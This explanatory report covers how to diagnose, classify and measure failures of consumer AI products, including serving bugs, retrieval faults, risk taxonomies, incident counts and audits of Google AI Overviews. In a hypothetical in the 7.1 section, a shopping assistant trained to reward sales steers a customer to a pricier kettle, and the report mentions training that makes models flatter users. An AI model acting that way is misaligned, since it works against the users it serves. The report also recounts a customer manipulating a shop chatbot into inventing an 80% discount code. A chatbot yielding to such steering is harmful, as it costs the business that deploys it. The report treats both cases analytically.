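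The other five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Kelley says in *Study*, the university's article on the research, that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. That fits the theory about rarely mentioned facts, which the experiment did not test. DeepSeek scored as the most persuadable on a separate measure of how easily arguments swayed the models. This was mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically, and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm, so the result may partly reflect the scoring.

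GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a customer would get in October 2026. Customers also rarely repeat a falsehood 50 times. Slepian argues that the underlying weakness has lasted, because he saw the same problems throughout the three-year study. But the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that some models had already become much better at resisting repeated falsehoods.

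GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when researchers showed them the responses again in a new conversation. If an assistant makes a mistake late in a long conversation but corrects it in a new one, the earlier conversation is a likely cause.

Noise is easier to isolate when a product displays its transcript of what the user said. If a voice assistant shows "fifty minutes" after someone says "fifteen", the speech recognition has failed, but the model that acts on the text may be fine. A restaurant that has a recording of a drive-through order can compare the audio, the transcript and the items on the till to find the first point where they disagree, which is where the error entered.

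### Faults in the software that runs the model

A bug in the software that runs a model can cause bad answers. Outsiders cannot inspect that software, so the best public evidence comes from post-mortems, in which a company explains an incident after dealing with it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the fault worse, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so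 some users had a much worse experience than others.

The second fault was easier to see. From 25 August, an error in the step that picks tokens sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the text. Replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

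The third fault could remove the most likely token from consideration. Before choosing a token at random, the software keeps only the most likely candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. Its engineers later traced the problem to steps that ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top candidates. Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to "No", which is the right answer, 0.08 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "Partly". If the software drops "No" and rescales the rest, the customer gets "Yes" 80% of the time and never gets the right answer.

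With the third bug, too, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, found matching reports from Opus 3 users, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The company's usual tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which hides the damage from a test that scores only the final answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. User reports contradicted each other because some users got bad results while others got normal ones.

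Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or time of day. Users could not have checked this or the percentages. They could check the company's public status page, but Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows the incident as resolved only on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. A status page with no current incident is therefore weak evidence that the servers are working properly.

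ChatGPT's nonsense replies of February 2024 also came from the token-picking step. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the software chose slightly wrong numbers when it converted the model's output into tokens, but only with certain configurations of graphics processors.

Blank replies usually have a different cause. On 19 February 2025, many ChatGPT users got no answer for about an hour and a half because a misconfigured internal experiment had overloaded the servers (OpenAI, *Elevated errors for ChatGPT*, 2025). A blank reply is not evidence about the model, so anyone comparing answers should leave that question out or ask it again later.

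### Retrieval faults

Products that search documents before answering can fail in the search or in the model. Typically, the software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input.

The closest passage may be on the wrong page. If a store sells a water-resistant jacket and a waterproof version with almost the same name and description, their numbers will be close together, and the search may pick the wrong one. The model then accurately summarizes the page for the wrong jacket. The customer sees a confidently worded answer with a real link, and has to notice that the link leads to a different product.

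A reply can also omit a detail that the source contains. A product page might call the jacket "ideal for wet weather" and say further down that it will not withstand more than ten minutes of rain. If the software splits the page between these sentences and retrieves only the first passage, the model never receives the limit. The model may also receive the complete passage but leave the limit out when condensing it into one sentence. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the store would have to fix the splitting in the first and the model or its instructions in the second.

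An outdated source can lead to an answer that used to be right. Many systems search a saved copy of a website, so if a store changes its returns policy on Monday, its assistant may still give the old one on Friday. Checking only the live page would wrongly suggest that the model invented the policy. An archived copy of the page, or the date the store last updated its search index, can show whether the assistant was using the old page.

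Google's glue-on-pizza answer had a different cause. The search found a page on the right subject, but the page was a joke.

Retrieval reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues note in their summary of earlier studies. But if a search finds nothing useful, the model can still guess, and the scoring rules still reward guessing. A customer may then see an invented answer beside a link that has little to do with it. Opening the link can help identify the cause. If the page contains the same mistake as the answer, that suggests the error came from the source. If the page covers the right product but contradicts the answer, the model probably misread it, received only part of it or ignored it. If the page is about something else, the search is the first thing to check.

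### Four tests

The tests that follow all require the exact request. Financial Express describes three hikers in California who used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta. The county sheriff claimed that it had advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. Their planned eight-hour ascent turned into a multi-day trip that ended in a rescue. Without the conversation, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice came from an inaccurate web page, a guess, or a question that mentioned only the climb up.

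Once the request is saved, the person investigating can rerun it, reword it, remove the retrieval step and switch the model, in that order. This order starts with the steps that need no special access and ends with those that change more of the product at once.

| Test | If the error stays | If the error goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same request in new conversations | A stable cause, such as a missing skill or a bad source | A random guess, a drifting conversation or a passing server fault |
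| Reword the request or clean up the input | Missing knowledge, or a fault elsewhere in the product | Sensitivity to the wording or to noise |
| Remove the retrieval | The model or the instructions around it | A wrong, partial or outdated source |
| Switch the model version | A rare fact, a shared bad source or a design fault | A weakness or server fault in the first model |

A few reruns that don't reproduce an error prove little. If a product gets a question wrong one time in five, it takes 14 independent reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's first fault, even 100 independent reruns would have missed it about 45% of the time. Repeating the question in the same conversation is a worse test, because the earlier answer becomes part of the input and sticky routing can send the request to the same faulty server. A repeated error can also mislead,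 because a product with a low temperature setting may give the same guess every time, which can make a made-up fact look firmly learned.

A reworded prompt should keep the original meaning and give no hint of the right answer. "Are you sure it's waterproof?" may push the assistant into changing its answer whether or not the first one was right. The results should also be compared with reruns of the original prompt. For example, the original wording might produce six wrong answers in ten runs, and a new wording one in ten. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive and worth another round of tests.

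A user can easily test whether web search caused an error if the chatbot lets them switch it off. The test is not conclusive, because a model relying on its training may make a new error, such as giving last year's price, or may happen to have learned the right answer. Store assistants rarely let customers switch off search, but a customer can paste the text of the correct page into the conversation and ask again. A right answer then suggests that the search had failed to supply the page, while a wrong one suggests that the model cannot use the text.

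Switching the model is the test most likely to mislead, since a newer version may also have different instructions and search tools, and may decline to answer more or less often. The change from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 was informative because the error was in counting letters, a skill that R1's written reasoning made visible. Kalai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, which suggests the fact was too rare for any of them to have learned. If all three had given the same wrong title, a mistake copied across the web would have been a more likely cause.

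If the same model works on one company's servers and fails on another's, a serving fault becomes much more likely. The stray characters in the output of Anthropic's Claude models did not affect customers who used the same models through outside cloud platforms. Someone who switched to a different Claude model at the time might have stopped seeing the stray characters and wrongly blamed the first model.

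The jacket example shows how the sequence works for the store's engineers, who can see more than a customer can. Suppose they ask the model whether the jacket is waterproof ten times, each in a new conversation, and it wrongly answers "Yes" six times. Asking whether the jacket would keep someone dry in an hour of heavy rain also produces six wrong answers, so the wording is probably not the cause. They then bypass the search and give the model the correct product page, and it answers correctly all ten times. The log shows that the search had been supplying the page for the more expensive jacket along with the right one, and the model had sometimes answered from the wrong page.

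If the engineers had switched to a newer model first, the errors might have fallen from six to two because the newer model was better at detecting the conflicting pages. The store might then have kept the newer model and left the search fault unfixed for every other pair of similar products.

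## Choosing the category in a risk taxonomy

After the store's engineers have traced the waterproof answer to a search fault, someone still has to classify it. A shared label lets other people find the failure, count it with similar ones and compare products. At least six of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains could apply to a bad answer from a consumer product. Slattery and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and put each risk in the single most relevant one, so much depends on the coder's judgement.

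### Telling 7.3 apart from its neighbours

The category closest to lack of capability or robustness (7.3) is false or misleading information (3.1), which covers AI systems that inadvertently produce incorrect information and so give users inaccurate beliefs. The two differ in whether the user ends up with a false belief. A shopper who reads that a jacket is waterproof when it isn't has been misinformed, so 3.1 applies. A driver who gets bacon on an ice cream has the wrong food but no significant false belief, so 7.3 fits better.

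Toxic content (1.2) covers hate speech, pornography, profanity and similar material that harms people through exposure. A chatbot that swears at a customer is working badly, but the insult harms the customer whether or not they believe it. The boundary is less clear for advice, because the longer description of 1.2 in the paper's supplement includes "hazardous or misleading high-risk advice", which could also describe a false statement about a medicine. One way to decide is to ask whether the advice would still be unacceptable if it were accurate. Accurate instructions for building a bomb would be, so they belong in 1.2. A wrong painkiller dose is dangerous because it is wrong, which points to 3.1, where Slattery and colleagues use misleading information about drugs as an example.

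Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) covers weaknesses that people exploit, including with prompts worded to produce biased or unsafe output. Whether somebody provoked the failure on purpose doesn't always settle the choice of category, because the longer description of 7.3 also mentions hostile input as something a system may be unfit to handle. If ordinary customers run into the same failure by accident, 7.3 is the better choice, because the weakness affects the product even without an attack.

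Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) covers problems caused by people trusting a system beyond its abilities. The supplement's example is someone in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot for therapy. A coder can ask whether a user with a realistic idea of the product would have been harmed. For example, a translation app may work well for menus, but a tourist who relies on it to sign a lease has made a mistake that better software would only partly prevent.

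The last neighbouring category, 7.1, covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their designers or users. The choice between 7.1 and 7.3 depends on whether the system could have done the task. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a more expensive kettle when asked for the cheapest. If it cannot sort prices, the failure belongs in 7.3. If it sorts prices correctly in every other test, and its training rewarded larger sales, 7.1 becomes plausible. The customer sees the same kettle either way, so a coder who picks 7.1 needs evidence that the system can sort prices. Slattery and colleagues list training that encourages a model to agree with its users as a source of false information (3.1), but the resulting flattery could equally count as a conflict of goals.

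Their causal coding also helps somewhat. For each risk in the database, they recorded whether the original document blamed an AI system or people, and whether the outcome was intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. An AI system's behaviour can be intentional in this sense. The table gives the shares for the six subdomains; the rest were mixed or unclear.

| Subdomain | Question that points to it | Blamed on AI | Blamed on people | Intentional | Unintentional |
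|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Did the product simply fail at its job? | 66% | 18% | 5% | 72% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Would a user come away believing something untrue? | 87% | 4% | 9% | 58% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Would the content be unacceptable even if accurate? | 84% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Did somebody provoke the failure on purpose? | 5% | 78% | 75% | 14% |
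| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Did the harm depend on trusting the product too far? | 23% | 45% | 12% | 58% |
| 7.1 Goals in conflict with people's | Could the system do the task, but did something else? | 74% | 8% | 52% | 14% |

Intent is a good way to identify attacks. About 79 of the roughly 105 risks in the database under 2.2 (security) are intentional, compared with only about six of the roughly 120 under 7.3 (lack of capability). Cause and intent barely help with the choice between 3.1 and 7.3, because both consist mostly of accidents attributed to AI, so the coder has to look at what the output did to the user. The percentages describe how writers present risks, and actual failures in consumer products may divide differently.

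### Four cases

Slattery and colleagues don't say in what order to consider the subdomains, but a fixed order should help two coders choose the same one. One workable order is attacks, conflicting goals, toxic content, false beliefs and misplaced trust, with subdomain 7.3 used only if none of the others fits.

By elimination, ChatGPT's nonsense replies of February 2024 fall under 7.3, because nobody provoked them, they served no other goal, they were not abusive, and a reader could hardly believe or rely on them. Within 7.3, they fit the situation that covers design faults and bugs, since OpenAI traced the problem to its own software. The supplement's description of 3.1 includes content that is "unintelligible", so a coder working from that sentence alone could choose 3.1. But the harms that follow in the same description all come from people believing something false, so 7.3 seems the better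 reading. The misspelt birthday card also falls under 7.3.

The device limit that Cursor's support bot invented belongs under 3.1. Customers had good reason to believe the rule, and some reportedly cancelled because of it. Overreliance fits less well, because the email came from the company's support address under a human name, and it is not excessive to trust a company about its own rules. The bot also failed at its job, which is a reason to consider 7.3, but the same is true of nearly every false answer, and 3.1 would be almost empty if that were enough to decide the category. It makes sense to add 7.3 as a secondary label, because the company's engineers will want to know about the failure as well as the false belief.

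The shop discount is harder to classify. According to the Russian sports site Championat, the owner of an online shop in Britain had used a chatbot for more than six months without trouble, and it had answered questions without offering discounts. Then one customer spent an hour chatting with it. He got it to demonstrate percentage calculations, pretended to be impressed, and moved on to discounts on a theoretical order. The chatbot produced a discount code that did not exist in the shop's system and offered 25% off, then 80%. The customer placed an order for £8,000, intending to pay only a fifth of it. When the owner asked him to cancel, he threatened to sue, and the owner cancelled the order himself.

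On its face, this is an attack (2.2). The customer steered the conversation on purpose, and the lack of a similar offer in six months suggests that ordinary questions did not trigger one. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3) is also a candidate, since it covers using an AI system to gain an advantage by cheating. It fits less well because the customer manipulated the chatbot and not another person, although the owner would have borne the loss. Lack of capability (7.3) is a reasonable secondary label because the chatbot could promise 80% off with nothing to check the promise, and Slattery and colleagues include missing safeguards in that category.

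Two further facts could change the label. If another customer had received an invented code just by asking "Do you have any discounts?", the manipulation would matter much less and the case would look like Cursor's, which is 3.1. It also matters how an order went through with a code that wasn't in the shop's system, because if the checkout accepted it, the shop had a second fault outside the chatbot. Championat doesn't explain this, and its short report relies on the owner's account, so 2.2 is provisional.

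The case of the Mount Shasta hikers, whom Gemini allegedly advised to take too little food and water, could fall under 3.1 or 5.1. If the chatbot understated what the climb required, the hikers believed something false and 3.1 applies. If it answered correctly for an eight-hour ascent and they relied on it for a route whose dangers they had not described, overreliance (5.1) is closer. Toxic content (1.2) does not fit, even though its description mentions hazardous advice, because there is nothing wrong with advice about food and water as such. Without the conversation, a coder can only record the sheriff's claim and mark the label as uncertain. Giving the wrong opening hours for a ski shop would also fall under 3.1, because the domains do not measure severity.

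### Causes and harms in one list

These cases point to a weakness in the Domain Taxonomy, which appears to mix causes with harms. "Lack of capability or robustness" describes a property of the system, "false or misleading information" describes an output and its effect on the reader, and "overreliance" describes the user's behaviour. One event can include all three, as when a search fault leads to a false answer, the shopper believes it without checking, and the jacket leaks. Two coders who agree on the facts can therefore choose different labels if one classifies the event by its first step and the other by its last.

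Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, use safety engineering terms that separate the links in the causal chain. A harm is a negative event that damages people, property or the environment. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others, so it comes before harm. They treat the risks in the MIT repository as equivalent to their own risk sources, but Slattery and colleagues describe the repository's Domain Taxonomy as capturing "consequent harms" and leave antecedents to the Causal Taxonomy. The two teams therefore place the same list at opposite ends of the chain. The Causal Taxonomy does not resolve this, because it records who caused a risk, whether on purpose and when, but has no category for a technical cause such as a search that fetched the wrong page.

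Slattery and colleagues defend the overlap because, they say, risks are interconnected and many span several domains. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which belongs with both misinformation and misuse. They also note that existing taxonomies tend to give up either clear boundaries or full coverage to get the other. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the categories in their catalogue overlap. They offer them as an aid to searching, with a separate taxonomy for readers who want one.

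The overlap matters more for counting incidents than for checking a product before launch. A product team that uses the 24 subdomains as a pre-launch checklist loses nothing if false answers come up under two headings, and may catch something it would otherwise have missed. But if each incident gets only one label, moving 50 chatbot errors from subdomain 7.3 to 3.1 makes one problem look smaller and the other larger, even though the errors are the same.

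The repository's own coding of other frameworks shows this effect. Of the 27 documents with at least one risk under 3.1, 12 have none under 7.3. These include the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST, which calls invented statements "confabulation". The 2025 International AI Safety Report has risks under 7.3 but none under 3.1. An invented refund rule is an information problem in the NIST profile and would most naturally be a reliability problem in the Safety Report. Someone searching the database for work on chatbot errors should therefore look under both categories.

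### Schemes that separate cause, harm and response

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) separates its labels into three linked lists. The first gives the system's goal, such as translation. The second gives the methods behind it, such as a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. The third gives technical causes of the failure, such as concept drift, meaning the world has changed since training. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and link it to the passage in the news report that supports it.

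An annotator starts with the goal, which is nearly always clear from the report, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then uses those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods, and from the methods the likely causes. For the invented Cursor rule, the goal would be customer support and the method would be a language model. The cause of ChatGPT's nonsense replies would be labelled "known", but the cause of the Cursor rule could only be "potential" because Anysphere published no technical account.

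In the first batch of 41 incidents, annotators gave each one an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes, and marked just over half of all the labels as only "potential". This overstates certainty less than assigning one confident category, and it suits failures with several causes. However, it takes skilled labour, and the early annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers. The method is also partly circular, because if annotators guess wrongly about a few early chatbot incidents, later annotators who look those up may repeat the guess.

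*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts only 188 incidents with labels from this scheme, out of more than 750. Another 2023 scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had labels on 214. It classifies incidents by harm rather than cause, separating tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may happen later. An editor could use both schemes on one incident to record a potential cause and an actual loss.

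*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compares the MIT repository with two collections of real events. It describes the MIT repository as broad but theoretical and aimed at developers. AIAAIC, an independent repository of more than 2,000 incidents, captures harm to people who never used the system but offers little technical detail. The OECD's incident monitor helps regulators compare countries. The paper's main criticism is that none of the three links a type of failure to a tested remedy. That criticism is fair from a shop owner's point of view, because a category code such as "3.1" or "7.3" is useful to them only if it leads to a repair. The paper also warns that the collections define harm, risk and incident differently, so adding their totals would be risky.

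### Incident counts and trends

Despite these problems, people use the MIT categories to count incidents. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 253 incidents under 7.3, only one more than the database had shown eight months earlier, while the counts for other categories changed much faster.

| Incidents on the database's MIT page | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 252 | 253 |
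| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 105 | 193 |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 116 | 115 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 88 | 105 |
| All of domain 7 (system safety, failures and limitations) | 270 | 261 |
| All of domain 4 (malicious actors and misuse) | 157 | 283 |

AI products are unlikely to have almost stopped failing during those months. The incidents reaching the database may have changed, with journalists and volunteers more interested in deepfake scams than in another wrong answer from a chatbot. Some failures that would once have been labelled 7.3 may also have been labelled 3.1, which gained 17 incidents. The table hints that labels are not fixed. Domain 7 shrank by nine incidents while 7.3 grew by one, so the other subdomains of Domain 7 together fell from 18 to eight. A count of past events can fall only if somebody removes incidents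 or changes their labels.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular language model with a small rate of hallucination can affect thousands of people, each in almost the same way. Editors of the database proposed treating such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, with the same causes and systems and similar harms. This keeps the list manageable, but one entry may then represent a fault that lasted an afternoon or one that misled customers for a year. A category's count can therefore stay at 253 while the number of affected people rises.

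MIT's own tracker applies the same taxonomy to reports from the same database but gives a different ranking. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* puts 426 incidents in domain 4, which is 35% of a total of about 1,200, and 329 of those are under fraud and scams (4.3). Domain 7 has 22%, or about 270, so lack of capability (7.3) cannot have more than that. Fraud is therefore clearly ahead of lack of capability in the tracker, while on the database's page it is behind by 60. The tracker covers more incidents than the 988 with labels on the database's page, and if many of the extra ones were recent scams, that would explain much of the gap.

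MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline* shows the share of incidents classified as false information (3.1) rising each year since 2022, while the share of 7.3 has fallen and the share of fraud has grown. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and malicious actors accounted for 57% in 2025. The falling share of 7.3 is therefore mostly a result of the rapid increase in deepfakes. For someone interested in shopping assistants and search engines, the rise in 3.1 is more relevant because wrong answers from chatbots tend to be classified there, but the tracker gives no separate figure for consumer products.

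### The June 2026 pilot

All these counts depend on labels from a language model. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of whether such labels are as good as those of human experts. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds read the raw reports of ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains, plus one more each from discrimination, malicious actors and system safety, the three most common. The reviewers labelled each item separately, using the same instructions as the software and no outside information, and then settled their differences to agree on a label.

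They classified every incident in five ways: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the three causal factors, the domain and the subdomain. For the causal factors, domains and subdomains, the team measured agreement as the share of identical labels. Severity and EU risk level have a natural order, so it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In outline,

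kappa = 1 − D/E

where D is the average squared gap between two raters' scores and E is the average gap, also squared, that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The two reviewers' independent ratings had a kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, which are fair and moderate agreement on the usual scale. Their disagreement on severity was 69% as large as would be expected by chance. The team thinks that incomplete reports, differences in experience and the amount of judgement required all contributed. The severity figure is better established because it is based on 100 ratings, compared with only ten for EU risk level.

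The team then ran eight models on the same incidents: four of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4. The team compared each model's labels with the reviewers' agreed labels, using the agreement between the two reviewers as the benchmark. All eight models were well above the benchmark on causal factors. On domains, most were close to it, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it. On subdomains, where the choice between 3.1 and 7.3 is made, the models below the benchmark missed it by about ten percentage points, which is equivalent to one incident.

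The models did much worse on EU risk level. Four of them, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2, had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the reviewers less than expected by chance. The team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions, then tested each one separately and all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human bar on all five classifications. Across all the models and instructions the team tried, 57% of the wrong EU risk levels were too low and 43% were too high.

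Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent. Over three runs on the same incident, it gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, against 69% for Haiku 4.5. If a tracker used a model as inconsistent as Haiku, its counts could change after a rerun even with no new incidents. Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

The pilot is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. A model that assigns nine of the ten incidents to the right subdomain could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. The MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges the small sample and treats gaps of one or two incidents as noise. It also acknowledges that the team used the same ten incidents to develop and score the new instructions, and it plans to hold back a separate set in future.

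The rate at which the human reviewers agreed is a lower bar for the models than it seems, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the agreed labels. Suppose each reviewer alone picks the right subdomain 80% of the time, and their discussion always ends with the right one. Working separately, they would agree about 64% of the time, or slightly more if they sometimes made the same mistake. A model that was right 65% of the time would then roughly match the human bar while being clearly worse than either reviewer. Comparing each reviewer's first answers with the agreed labels would have set a stricter bar, but it would have favoured the reviewers, who wrote those labels.

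A more basic limit for consumer products is that the sample contained only one incident from the misinformation domain and two from system safety, so at most three of the ten could have tested the boundary between 3.1 and 7.3. Nobody has yet shown that people or models can apply that boundary reliably.

The pilot's plans for future work include an idea that could help, which is to have a model score how relevant each category is to an incident instead of choosing one label. The invented Cursor rule might then score high on 3.1 and fairly high on 7.3, and a researcher could find it under either. In the meantime, the team intends to relabel the entire database with the improved model and instructions. The totals for 7.3 and 3.1 may then rise or fall sharply, and anyone comparing them with the figures from 2025 or July 2026 will need to check which version of the labels they are using.

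## Measuring how often a product fails

A count of incidents can't show whether a product fails once in ten uses or once in ten million, because nobody records the uses that go well. To estimate a rate, someone has to audit the product by testing it from outside with a set of queries and scoring the answers by a stated rule. In 2026, audits of Google's AI Overviews produced failure rates from 9% to 61%, and both figures come from the same study. The 9% counts only overviews that answered the question wrongly. The 61% also includes overviews that answered correctly but made at least one claim that their cited sources did not support.

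### Choosing the questions

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe one of the broadest audits so far, which they ran at Washington University in St. Louis. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected the trending searches in 19 topic categories from Google Trends and ran them on Google from a server in Virginia. Each search used a new browser session so earlier searches could not influence the results. The software saved any AI Overview that appeared and the pages it cited. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview.

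The audit used searches that people had typed, which is a strength, but trending searches aren't typical of all searches. About half were about sport, which is unsurprising during the US college basketball tournament. Only 158 were about shopping, and Google showed an overview for 23 of them. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about how often Google misdescribes products.

The wording of a search also affects whether an overview appears. Google showed one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. ADM+S Centre (2026) reports an Australian study that found overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined, while Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5% of political searches. Both figures can be right because the studies used different searches in different countries, but neither shows how often overviews appear across all searches.

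Xu and colleagues could check an overview only against the pages it cited. To find wrong answers directly, a tester needs questions with known answers. The AI startup Oumi ran such a test for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions compiled by OpenAI. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

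Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. The second complaint is stronger, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed during screening, which makes them harder than ordinary searches. One question that an overview got wrong was which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

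Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, defends Oumi's study against Google's criticism. Google prefers its own SimpleQA Verified, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the same questions, but Webb notes that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. This mostly answers the objection that SimpleQA contains mistakes, although three points is a third of a 9% error rate. It doesn't answer the objection that the questions are unrealistic, because SimpleQA Verified contains the same kind of question. The Decoder adds that the study doesn't show whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

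Some auditors deliberately choose a narrow or hostile set of prompts. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, where wrong answers matter more than they do on less serious topics. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, includes prompts that assume a false claim is true and prompts written as if by someone trying to spread one. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a way to test models where the stakes are highest. The resulting failure rate measures how a chatbot handles difficult prompts, so it is probably higher than the rate ordinary customers encounter.

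An audit's results also depend on the language of its questions. Stanford HAI describes an audit of six chatbots on same-day news from six of the BBC's regional services. Although only one of those services publishes in English, nine of the ten sites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. The chatbots also did worse on news in Hindi, which an audit with only English questions would have missed.

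Testers also have to choose between the app that customers use and the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact used an API to test how chatbots handled false claims about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that Full Fact had tested out-of-date Gemini models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact replied that it cannot tell which version people are using in apps or online. An API lets a tester choose the model, but it can leave out the search tools and instructions that shape the finished product. A store measuring how often its own assistant fails should test the assistant on its website.

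### Counting claims, answers or tasks

An overview usually makes several statements, and some can be right while others are wrong, so Xu and colleagues scored each claim separately. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning model to split each overview into separate facts. A sentence calling a jacket waterproof and machine-washable, for example, would become two claims. Grok then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels. After excluding 92 overviews that contained no claims or cited only social media, the team had 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

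| Label | Share of claims | What it means | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page supports the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | 4.4% | The cited pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page has 2023) |
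| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The bottom three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported, and nearly two-thirds of those are omissions. An omitted claim may still be true, but it is a fault because readers cannot check it by following the links. A claim can also match its source and be false, as when Google repeated a Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce. The 11.0% therefore measures how faithfully overviews reflect their sources, and the share of false claims could be higher or lower.

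Readers see whole overviews, so they may care more about how many contain at least one unsupported claim. The average overview in the audit made about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 78% of overviews (1 − 0.89¹³) would contain at least one unsupported claim. In the audit, 58% did.

The main reason is probably that unsupported claims cluster. If the software retrieves a poor page, several claims in the same overview are likely to be unsupported, while other overviews have none. Overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 each, whereas independent errors would have produced about 1.8. Overviews also vary in length, up to 64 claims, and short ones have fewer claims that could be unsupported.

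The results of Oumi's test depend heavily on what is counted. Webb reports that 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews contained the right answer, that the cited sources supported 67% of their claims, and that only 39% of overviews were both right and fully supported. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers lacking full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown gives the same two numbers as shares of all overviews, including wrong ones. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%.

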